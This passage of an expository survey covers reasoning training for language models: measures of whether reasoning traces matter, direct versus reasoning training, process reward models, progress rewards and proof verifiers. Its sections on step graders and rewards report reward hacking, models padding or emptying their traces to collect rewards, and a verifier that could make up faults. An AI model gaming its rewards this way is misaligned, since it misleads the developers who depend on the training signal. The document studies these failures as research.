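JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has two outcomes, giving the answer $a$ or not giving it. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the two probabilities of giving $a$ are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

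Suppose a model has to work out 17 × 6 + 5, and its trace is cut at four evenly spaced points, the last of them at the end. If the probability that it answers 107 is 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 at these points, the divergences from the final value are 0.53, 0.53, 0.15 and 0, and CIR, their average, is about 0.30. If the probability is already 0.9 at every cut, CIR is 0, and the model would have given the same answer without most of its trace. The average can miss the effect of early tokens, because a long trace whose first few tokens settle the answer also scores close to 0.

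Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader can recover the answer from the trace alone. The experimenters delete the answer from the trace, which leaves $z'$, and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. If $\hat y$ is the answer this reader arrives at, then

$$\mathrm{SR}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat y(q,z')=\hat y(z'),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

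A trace that reads "17 × 6 = 102, then add 5" leads the reader to 107 with or without the question, so it scores 1. A trace that reads "I will multiply first and then add" leads to 107 only if the reader also has the question, so it scores 0. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because a capable reader can fill in missing steps. It also penalizes a sound trace that uses numbers from the question without repeating them. Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct.

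### Where the reasoning runs came out ahead

CIR fell during reasoning training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, so cutting the trace short hardly changed the answer. The final CIR and SR values largely predict whether reasoning training beat direct-answer training. On tasks where both ended below 0.15, accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) was on average 0.053 lower with reasoning training than with direct-answer training. On tasks where at least one ended higher, it was on average 0.18 higher with reasoning training.

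In the low-scoring group, the traces often turned into plans that the model never carried out. On matrix manipulation, for example, the model listed the operations it would perform but wrote down no intermediate matrices. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on Futoshiki, a number puzzle, its trace shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the prompt. The outcome reward gave the model no incentive to write more.

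Yu and colleagues conclude that the model can solve these tasks without reasoning. The results are also consistent with another explanation, that reasoning may help but the model never wrote enough useful reasoning for training to reinforce. Tasks on which the traces mattered little before training tended to be the ones on which they mattered little afterwards, with a rank correlation between initial and final values of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 0.5. They also rose on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, where CIR went from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42 as accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56.

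### Two remedies for empty traces

The first remedy helps decide between these explanations. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and collected worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the reasoning text of a few of these solutions, leaving out the final answer field, and then ran the same reinforcement learning.

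| Expert traces before reinforcement learning | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without expert traces and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets of traces. So reasoning could raise accuracy even on tasks where it had seemed unnecessary, once the model had seen examples of how to do it. The −0.053 is therefore a poor guide to what reasoning can contribute, since it partly reflects a small model's failure to find good traces by itself. However, the comparison favours the reasoning runs, because the direct runs received no help from o3-mini.

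The second remedy needs no expert. Yu and colleagues added one of the two measures to the outcome reward:

$$r=r_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{SR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r=r_{\text{outcome}}+\beta\,\mathrm{CIR}.$$

They estimated CIR from ten cuts per trace to save computation. Weights of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1$ worked best. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its trace, so the team also computed a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and it rose too.

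Sample traces from these runs show that the measures do not guarantee sound reasoning. One task asks for the minimum number of swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. After training with the CIR reward, the model filled two lists with unexplained numbers and concluded that the answer was 557. After training with the SR reward, it gave "11111000000" as an example of an alternating string. The rewards produced more concrete working, but some of it was nonsense. Accuracy did not improve, which suggests that making an answer depend on the trace is not enough to improve the answer.

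### Direct answers often win on images

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result a year earlier in *To Think or Not To Think*. They trained vision-language models, which take images as well as text, using GRPO with and without a thinking phase. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two sizes of Qwen2-VL.

| Test | 2B, thinking | 2B, direct | 7B, thinking | 7B, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
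| CVBench (counting, depth, spatial relations) | 70.4 | 76.8 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| PuzzleVQA (visual puzzles) | 52.5 | 70.9 | 66.6 | 80.7 |
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 44.9 | 48.8 | 64.6 | 59.1 |
| MathVision (harder mathematics with figures) | 16.5 | 13.5 | 21.7 | 18.1 |

Direct training was also much faster, taking 139 minutes for the 2B model in the CVBench comparison, while training with thinking took 599. On image classification, even the thinking runs moved towards direct answers, as response length dropped sharply at certain steps while the accuracy reward rose.

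To find out why reasoning lowered accuracy rather than just wasting time, Li and colleagues had the model answer first and explain afterwards. The 2B model then scored 73.7% on CVBench and 64.7% on PuzzleVQA, between the thinking and direct runs on both. Text written after an answer cannot change that answer, so the remaining gap with the direct run presumably arose during training. Skipping the thinking phase at test time improved the thinking models on CVBench and the puzzles but left them far behind the direct ones, which also suggests a problem in training. One plausible cause is noise, because GRPO's estimates come from a handful of responses and push the model towards some traces and away from others at random, even when no trace is more useful than another.

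The two conditions in this study differ in more than the room for reasoning. The direct runs also dropped the format reward and required the whole output to match the answer exactly, which kept the model from including any working in its response. The mathematics runs limited responses to 512 tokens, so they show the effect of brief reasoning but not of reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

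Li and colleagues also let the model decide whether to think. Every run ended up either always thinking or never thinking. On mathematics, the 2B model settled on direct answers and the 7B model on reasoning. Overall, the runs scored about as well as the better of the two fixed formats, or higher. Some later work treats direct training as the default for recognition. He, Tan and Peng (2026), in *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models*, cite this result as their reason for training 2B and 3B models to classify plants and animals without thinking.

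### Shortcuts in the data can hide the value of reasoning

Flaws in the training questions can also affect whether reasoning helps. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or intend. A typical question asks where one character thinks another will look for an object. In Hi-ToM, a popular collection, a model can answer 95% of the questions correctly by naming the place where the object was when the outermost character in the question left the scene. Zhong and colleagues found such shortcuts in four of the eight collections they examined. They then trained Qwen2.5 models on collections with and without shortcuts.

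| Training and test data | Size | Direct, supervised | Direct, reinforcement | Reasoning, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM (no shortcut found) | 3B | 77.4 | 60.1 | 83.0 |
| OpenToM (no shortcut found) | 7B | 83.1 | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| ExploreToM (shortcuts) | 3B | 96.4 | 95.8 | 93.2 |
| ExploreToM (shortcuts) | 7B | 95.8 | 96.1 | 94.3 |

Reasoning did clearly better than direct answering on OpenToM and slightly worse on ExploreToM, with the same models and algorithms. A model that can apply a simple rule in one pass gains nothing by writing it out. This may also explain some of the tasks on which Yu and colleagues saw no benefit from reasoning, since they suspect the model learned shortcuts for manipulating matrices.

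The OpenToM rows also show that the benefit of reasoning depends on the kind of direct training it is compared with. The 3B reasoning model beat direct reinforcement learning by 23 points but beat supervised training on the bare answers by less than 6. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct direct answer only after the model samples it, while supervised fine-tuning supplies the correct answer every time. Supervised training is therefore often the stronger baseline when questions come with an answer key, and comparing only against direct reinforcement learning can overstate the benefit of reasoning.

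### When supervised direct training beats reasoning

In one forecasting study, training to answer directly worked better than training to reason. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, gave language models a research goal and two ideas, and had them predict which idea would score higher on a given benchmark. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the better idea with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. Supervised fine-tuning on the label alone brought Qwen3-8B to 77.1%, while four versions trained by reinforcement learning to reason first scored between 68.9% and 72.7%. Some of the reasoning versions did better than the direct one on two outside test sets. The study had no run that used reinforcement learning without reasoning, so its results don't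 separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training method.

The quality of the written argument made almost no difference to the accuracy of the reasoning versions. The version with the highest score on the main test, 72.7%, hardly reasoned. Partway through training, the model stopped writing reasoning but still received the format reward. When Mule and colleagues penalized responses shorter than 600 characters, the model repeated three or four sentences before giving its label. A version that first learned from a small set of example traces kept producing coherent arguments and scored 71.4%. Another version started from the same examples but was trained with Dr. GRPO. It also scored 71.4%, even though its arguments shrank to remarks such as one idea being "more recent", when the descriptions contained no dates.

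*MIMESIS* (2026), a paper on models that imitate human users, describes a similar collapse with a different outcome. After one round of reinforcement learning, the median output on the MISTAKES test was a single word, and accuracy was 36.0. With added supervision on thought traces, a 9B model wrote a median of 583 words and reached 63.0. In separate reinforcement learning runs, models trained with reasoning finished 1.8 points ahead of those trained without it at 4B, and 1.5 points ahead at 9B, on the team's training score for realism.

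Judging stories, like forecasting research, requires a model to read two texts and pick one, but here the reasoning models were more accurate than the answer-only ones. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of creative writing at five sizes from 0.6B to 14B. At every size, judges that learned to reason through GRPO agreed with a larger reference judge more often than judges that learned to give only a verdict through supervised fine-tuning. But when the team used the judges to train writers, the answer-only judges produced the better-rated writer in seven of eight matched settings. The reference judge that supplied those ratings was also an answer-only model, which may have biased the result, and a limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. As in the forecasting study, the reasoning and answer-only models differed in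 training method as well as format.

### Reasoning or a larger model for the same compute?

Even where reasoning improves accuracy, its extra tokens use computation that a developer could put towards a larger model. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *Scale or Reason?*, using supervised fine-tuning alone. A teacher model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answered every prompt once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. The team then trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes to reproduce either the reasoning and its answer or the answer given without reasoning. The table gives average accuracy in per cent after training on 1.3 million general examples, first for models trained without reasoning and then for those trained with it.

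| Tasks | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open-ended | 17.7 → 22.4 | 24.1 → 43.7 | 39.9 → 55.4 | 45.0 → 66.3 | 53.6 → 74.7 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 28.6 → 29.9 | 41.2 → 56.1 | 60.3 → 70.9 | 63.9 → 85.7 | 76.2 → 90.9 |
| General, open-ended | 24.9 → 41.3 | 37.0 → 60.5 | 52.2 → 64.7 | 56.4 → 70.4 | 66.1 → 74.2 |
| General, multiple choice | 49.6 → 43.5 | 65.2 → 65.0 | 72.0 → 75.6 | 79.1 → 84.2 | 82.3 → 90.4 |

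Models trained to reason do better on almost all tasks than models of the same size trained on ordinary answers. On open-ended mathematics, the 3B reasoning model beats the 14B ordinary model. But the reasoning examples were 5 to 20 times as long, and at equal compute the advantage mostly disappeared. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B ordinary model matched a 3B reasoning model with a fifth of the training compute. On open-ended mathematics, a 7B ordinary model performed about as well as a 1.5B reasoning model, and the reasoning model took 1.6 times as much compute to train.

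Boizard and colleagues found that training to reason became competitive with training to answer directly on open-ended tasks from 7B parameters upwards, most clearly when they counted the compute used to generate answers. Small models wasted more of that compute because they gave more wrong answers, and wrong answers had longer reasoning traces than right ones, about twice as long at 0.5B and 1.5 times as long at 14B. Developers can avoid some of this extra compute by training on both direct answers and reasoning examples. Training first on direct answers and then on reasoning, with reasoning making up only a quarter of the examples, gave most of the full gain on open-ended mathematics. Shuffling the two kinds together, with 25–50% reasoning, raised mathematics scores well above those from training on direct answers alone while keeping answers short.

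### Which tasks benefit, and at what size

Training to reason helps most on problems where each step needs the result of an earlier one and the model can write those steps down. These include mathematics, questions about nested beliefs, and translating written problems into code for an optimisation program. On the translation task, *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) reports that removing the reasoning block under an outcome reward sharply lowered accuracy on most benchmarks, especially the logically demanding ones, and raised it slightly on the easiest. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks* that rewarding models for thinking more can help with complicated visual tasks and harm simple ones.

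For labelling and recognition, direct training usually does as well or better, with much less computation. *To Think or Not To Think* found this for images, and in *GenCLS++* (2025), a study of text classification, adding a rationale during reinforcement learning did not seem to improve accuracy. Both model sizes also did better without reasoning on visual puzzles, even though these seem to require several steps. Li and colleagues suggest that words are poorly suited to such puzzles, or that a 7B model is still too weak to solve them by reasoning. A developer therefore cannot choose between the two methods by task type alone, because the better choice also depends on whether the model can write reasoning steps that help.

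That ability grows with model size, so the small-model results are limited evidence about larger models. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, most tasks ended low on both measures at 1.5B, while more ended with high sufficiency at 7B. The largest model in any of these training comparisons was Boizard and colleagues' 14B model, so no result here shows how a frontier model would perform after the same reinforcement learning without room to reason.

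For larger models, the closest evidence from 2026 concerns prompting. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 36 models, including the commercial flagship Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off. They obtained direct answers either by asking the model for the final answer alone or by writing the opening of the answer for it and stopping it after 16 more tokens. On 398 competition problems, Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points from a chain of thought when compared with the first method and 16.0 points when compared with the second. The gains differed mostly because Qwen4-Max wrote long answers to 79% of the problems when asked for the answer alone.

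A large model thus still benefits from writing out its reasoning on competition mathematics, though training it to answer directly might narrow the 16-point gap. *Scale or Reason?* probably understates the value of reasoning, because nothing prevented the teacher's ordinary answers from containing some working. Ariel and colleagues found that 16 of 20 published comparisons let models reason in their supposedly direct answers. They add that three leading developers' current flagship models no longer let users turn reasoning off, so anyone who wants a direct answer has to ask for it or force it.

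## Does grading each step work better than grading only the answer?

Yu and colleagues' models produced some unsound reasoning with every reward the researchers used, and the obvious remedy is to score each step. Step scores have clearly helped graders pick the best of several finished solutions. Using them as a training reward has raised accuracy in some experiments and made training collapse in others, depending largely on where the scores come from.

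### Where step scores come from

The most direct way to get step labels is to ask people for them. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had labellers mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark only the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or would have to be undone to reach the right solution. They counted every step before it as correct and the rest as incorrect. Even on school-level problems, they discarded about 20% of their data because annotators disagreed too often or found the problem ambiguous.

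A cheaper method cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it many times, and scores the step by the share of attempts that reach the correct answer. This needs only an answer key, but the score depends on the model that finishes the solution. A sound step gets a low score if the model is too weak to build on it, while a model that tends to notice and repair mistakes raises the score of a wrong step. *FreePRM* (2025) lists heavy computation and unreliable labels as the main drawbacks of such automatic methods.

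Both methods are too slow to apply to every response during a long training run, so developers usually train a grader, called a process reward model, to predict the scores. After each step, Lightman and colleagues' grader estimates the probability that the step is correct. To compare whole solutions, they multiply these probabilities, so a solution with steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.405.

### Rewarding progress

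Steps can be correct and still useless. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued that a step's reward should measure how much the step improves the chance of success. Let $Q^\mu_h$ be the chance that a model $\mu$, which they call the prover, reaches the correct answer when it continues from the first $h$ steps. The progress reward for step $h$ is

$$r_h = Q^\mu_h - Q^\mu_{h-1}.$$

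Suppose a problem asks for the price of 3 boxes of 12 pens at 2 euros a pen, and the prover continues the solution ten times from each point.

| Step | Correct endings out of 10 | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|
| (Problem only) | 5 | |
| 1. "3 × 12 = 36 pens" | 8 | +0.3 |
| 2. "Now I need the price of 36 pens" | 8 | 0 |
| 3. "36 × 2 = 62, so the answer is 62" | 0 | −0.8 |

An outcome reward would discourage all three steps equally. The progress reward credits the first step, ignores the second and penalizes the third. The three rewards add up to −0.5, which is the outcome (0) minus the chance of success at the start (0.5). The intermediate terms cancel for any solution, so a model cannot raise its total by padding. If the reward were $Q^\mu_h$ itself, padding would raise the total, because the empty second step would earn 0.8. When Setlur and colleagues used $Q^\mu_h$ as the reward with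 a strong prover, training produced models that only rephrased the question. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that rewarding progress under any prover leaves the best policy unchanged, while rewarding $Q^\mu_h$ can make a worse policy score highest.

Whether the progress reward helps depends on the prover. If the prover is the model in training, the reward adds nothing, because reinforcement learning on the outcome already reinforces each step, on average, in proportion to how much it raises the model's own chance of success. A prover that nearly always fails, or nearly always succeeds, gives every step a progress of about zero. Setlur and colleagues suggest a prover that makes $K$ attempts and succeeds if any of them does. If a step raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.1 to 0.3, progress is 0.20 when $K = 1$, 0.42 when $K = 4$ and only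 0.03 when $K = 32$.

Setlur and colleagues trained graders to predict progress and added the graders' scores to the outcome reward when training two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Test accuracy was more than 7% higher than with the outcome reward alone, and training reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. The 2B model was the best prover (the model used to measure progress) for training both models. They report that earlier automatically trained graders had produced gains of only 1–2%.

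### Sounder reasoning, similar answers

Uesato and colleagues had run the first thorough comparison two years earlier, with a 70B model on GSM8K. Their reinforcement learning repeated STaR's cycle of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning. They selected solutions by the final answer, by the score of a grader trained on final answers, or by the score of a grader trained on human labels for each step. They reported final-answer error, which is the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains a mistake. In one such case, the model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reached the correct total of 12.

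| Starting model | Criterion in reinforcement learning | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | Final answer | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Five examples in the prompt | Outcome-trained grader | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Final answer | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Outcome-trained grader | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | Step-trained grader | 3.8% | 12.9% |

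The trace errors usually compared, 12.4% for answer-only reinforcement learning and 3.8% for step-graded reinforcement learning, come from systems that started from different models. Answer-only training that started from the fine-tuned model had a trace error of 3.7%, about the same as step grading. Imitating human solutions, which Uesato and colleagues also count as process-based training, therefore explains most of the gap. These figures are rough because they come from 200 problems per model, and the 12.4% could be anything from 2.1% to 22.8% depending on whether one rater or two had to flag a mistake for it to count.

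A grader trained only on final answers reduced trace error almost as much as one trained on steps. Its predictions matched 85% of the human step labels but only 77% of the answer labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step is easier for a grader than working out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers.

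### Choosing a solution and training on the score

The best-known evidence for step grading comes from Lightman and colleagues, who compared graders rather than the models that write solutions. They kept the solution-writing model fixed and used each grader to pick one of many sampled solutions. With graders built on GPT-4, the step-trained grader picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, and its lead over an outcome-trained grader grew with the number of samples. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per problem, the step-trained grader reached 72.9%, the outcome-trained grader 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

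The two large graders had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison at a smaller scale. They used the large step-trained grader in place of human labellers and trained small graders on identical solutions with different labels. Graders trained on step labels did better than those trained on final-answer labels at every amount of data. They also did better than graders trained on the large grader's verdict on each whole solution, which rejects correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. Labels that show where a mistake occurs therefore help a grader learn more than labels that show only that a solution contains one.

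A grader that is good at choosing among samples may still be a poor training reward. When the model is fixed, the grader's errors matter only if a sample triggers them. Reinforcement learning trains the model to produce more of whatever the grader overrates, until the grader is scoring text unlike anything in its own training data.

Training on step scores alone can fail quickly. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports runs with Qwen2.5 models trained this way. With a grader trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations and the run on the 1.5B model after several hundred. A grader trained without step labels was more robust, but on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B both graders led to reward hacking before training finished.

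These runs already used a defence from *Stop Summation* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* adds up the rewards of a step and all later steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that this compounds the grader's errors and lets the model exploit steps that the grader scores too highly. *Stop Summation* uses the lowest of these rewards instead of their sum. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, adding a fifth at 0.9 raises the sum from 2.9 to 3.8 but leaves the minimum at 0.2. The method delays reward hacking, but *Stop Summation* considers hacking inevitable when the grader's scores are the only reward.

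### Why DeepSeek-R1 had no step grader

Guo and colleagues tried process reward models while developing DeepSeek-R1 and listed them among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct because automatic labels were unreliable and human labelling would not scale. They also ran into reward hacking.

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions at about the same time. They add that a wrong step can be useful, because finding that an approach fails narrows the search. A grader that penalizes every incorrect step would discourage the backtracking that long traces depend on. Protecting a grader from hacking also means retraining it as the model changes, which requires fresh step labels throughout the run. Estimating those labels by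 sampling takes about ten times as many responses as sampling whole solutions.

Much of the work since then keeps the answer check and tries to limit the damage from bad step scores. *VeriGate* treats the central problem as how to add step scores to GRPO while keeping the answer check's reliability. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) responds to noisy scores by concentrating on the first incorrect step, because finding it is a more objective task for a grader than judging the exact merit of every line.

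### Matching steps to a reference solution

When a data set includes worked solutions, a program can score steps without a learned grader. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) did this for GSM8K. Their process reward is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on this reward, the outcome reward, and three weighted averages of the two.

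| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 33.13% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |

The process reward's ten-point lead is far larger than the sampling error of about 1.4 points on a 1,319-question test. But each row comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. A small amount of process reward lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, while larger amounts raised it. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two signals conflict at that weighting, but ordinary variation between runs could also produce such a dip.

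The reasoning traces did not improve along with the answers. On 45 questions, the model trained only on process rewards wrote valid reasoning 22% of the time, compared with 40% for the model trained on the outcome reward, 56% for the untrained model and 60% for the model trained on the 90/10 mixture. The process-only model also wrote the longest chains relative to the reference solutions, with duplicated steps and contradictions. The abstract nevertheless reports that process-only training improves step validity. Rewarding a model for matching individual calculations evidently does not ensure that they form a coherent argument.

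It is doubtful that the accuracy gain would hold for larger models or harder problems. A weak model often gets all five of its sampled answers to a question wrong, in which case it learns nothing from the outcome reward but still gets partial credit from the process reward. A stronger model has this problem less often on the same questions. The process reward also compares each solution with a single reference route of 2 to 11 short steps. Competition problems have many valid routes, and a trace of several thousand tokens that explores and backtracks would match the reference poorly even if it were right. The "process only" reward was also partly an outcome reward, because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the answer.

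### Step scores from answer labels

Cui and colleagues' method, PRIME, gets step scores from the answer check alone. It uses an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The grader is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and it scores each token by how much more likely it finds that token than a fixed reference model does:

$$r_\phi(y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

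If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the grader gives it 0.4, the token's score is $\beta\log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. If the grader gives it 0.1, the score is about $-0.69\beta$. The token scores add up to a score for the whole response, and training adjusts the grader until this total predicts whether the answer is correct.

During reinforcement learning, the trainer checks the answers in each batch of responses and uses the results to update the grader. The updated grader then scores every token, and the trainer combines these scores with the outcome reward to update the policy. The grader can therefore be trained on the model's latest responses without new step labels. With a lightly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting model, PRIME was 2.5 times as sample-efficient as training on the outcome reward alone and performed 6.9% better on hard mathematics problems.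 Cui and colleagues found that updating the grader during training was essential.

PRIME improves credit assignment, but it does not independently check whether each step is sound. Its labels constrain only the total score for each response, and token scores of +3 and −1 fit a total of 2 as well as +1 and +1 do. The grader can distinguish them only by comparing many responses. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) treats this ambiguity as the method's main weakness and tries to make the scores reflect step quality more accurately. However, *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that adding automatically generated step labels to its grader's training did not improve it further, so answer labels may already provide most of the information in such step labels.

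### Is learning from outcomes harder in principle?

Jia and colleagues asked how much information a learner loses when it sees only totals. In their setting, every step has a true reward, and the learner has a fixed set of recorded attempts with only the total reward of each. It estimates the step rewards by least squares, choosing the ones whose sums best match the totals, much as a shopper could work out prices from enough receipts for different baskets. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the same quantity under the estimated step rewards. Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

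$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\right|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|\mathcal D|}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal D|$ the number of recorded attempts and $|\mathcal R|$ the number of reward functions considered. $C$ measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes that action in that situation to how often the policy that produced the data did. The error shrinks with more data and grows only polynomially with the number of steps. In this sense outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, and Jia and colleagues infer that any gap between them in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

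The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the data cover what the new policy will do, and that the total reward is the sum of the true step rewards. For language models, coverage is the assumption most in doubt. The bound is useful when many attempts pass through the same situations, as a robot's attempts do in a room. A language model's situation is the entire text so far, which differs from one trace to the next. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ then becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole texts. If the new policy makes each of 100 tokens 1.1 times as likely, that ratio is about 14,000.

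The theorem also covers learning from a fixed data set, while RLVR has the model generate its own attempts. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied the latter case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* and found that outcome feedback can still be efficient when coverage is good. But they constructed a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters $d$ under outcome feedback, and only as roughly $d^2$ with feedback on each step.

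The assumption that step rewards add up to the outcome reward also limits the theorem. Under this assumption, a flawed step that does not lower the total counts as harmless, so the theorem applies to a policy's score but not to trace error.

### When a right answer is not enough

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reach right answers through bad reasoning, in mathematics and in a task where a model critiques two responses and names the better one. In mathematics, right answers with invalid working were very rare. In the comparison task, where a guess is right half the time, 20–30% of correct verdicts rested on flawed critiques, even from leading models of the time. Wang and colleagues then added a bonus when the verdict was right and the critique shared its main points with one written by a person. Two models,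 with 7B and 8B parameters, consistently did better with this bonus than with a reward for the verdict alone.

Mathematical proofs are a harder case because there may be no short answer to check, and the value lies in the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs by rewarding the quality of the whole proof. Experts first graded sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fatally flawed. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict its grade, rewarding it with $1-|s'-s|$ when it predicted $s'$ and the expert grade was $s$.

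This reward had the usual weakness of an outcome reward, because the verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade, even if it made up the faults it listed. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades.

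The proof-writing model had to follow each proof with an assessment of its own work. For output in the required format, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the verifier's grade for the proof, $s'$ the grade the model gave itself and $m$ the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect earns 0. If it describes the faults accurately it earns up to 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model does best by finding and repairing faults before it submits.

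As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. The team had the verifier check each new proof many times and kept a low grade only if the meta-verifier confirmed the errors cited for it. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels entirely replaced human ones.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Expert markers confirmed these results, which depended on a great deal of computation at test time. The system began with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

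*DeepSeekMath-V2* grades the reasoning in each proof with a single score rather than step by step, so the method does not help with credit assignment. It changes what counts as a correct outcome from a matching number to an argument that holds up when checked. The study includes no run with an answer-only reward on the same problems, so it does not measure how much the verifier's reward added.

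## Does rewarding a single correct answer narrow the range of problems a model can solve?

DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs of each problem, so it can succeed even if most of them fail. Ordinary outcome rewards instead optimise pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Since 2025 researchers have disputed whether training for pass@1 leaves a model able to solve fewer problems than its base model when both get many attempts.

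### One attempt and many can rank models differently

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. Its chance of at least one success is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and its score on a test is the average of this quantity over the problems. Suppose a test has two problems. Model A solves them with probabilities 0.9 and 0, and model B with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3.

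| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

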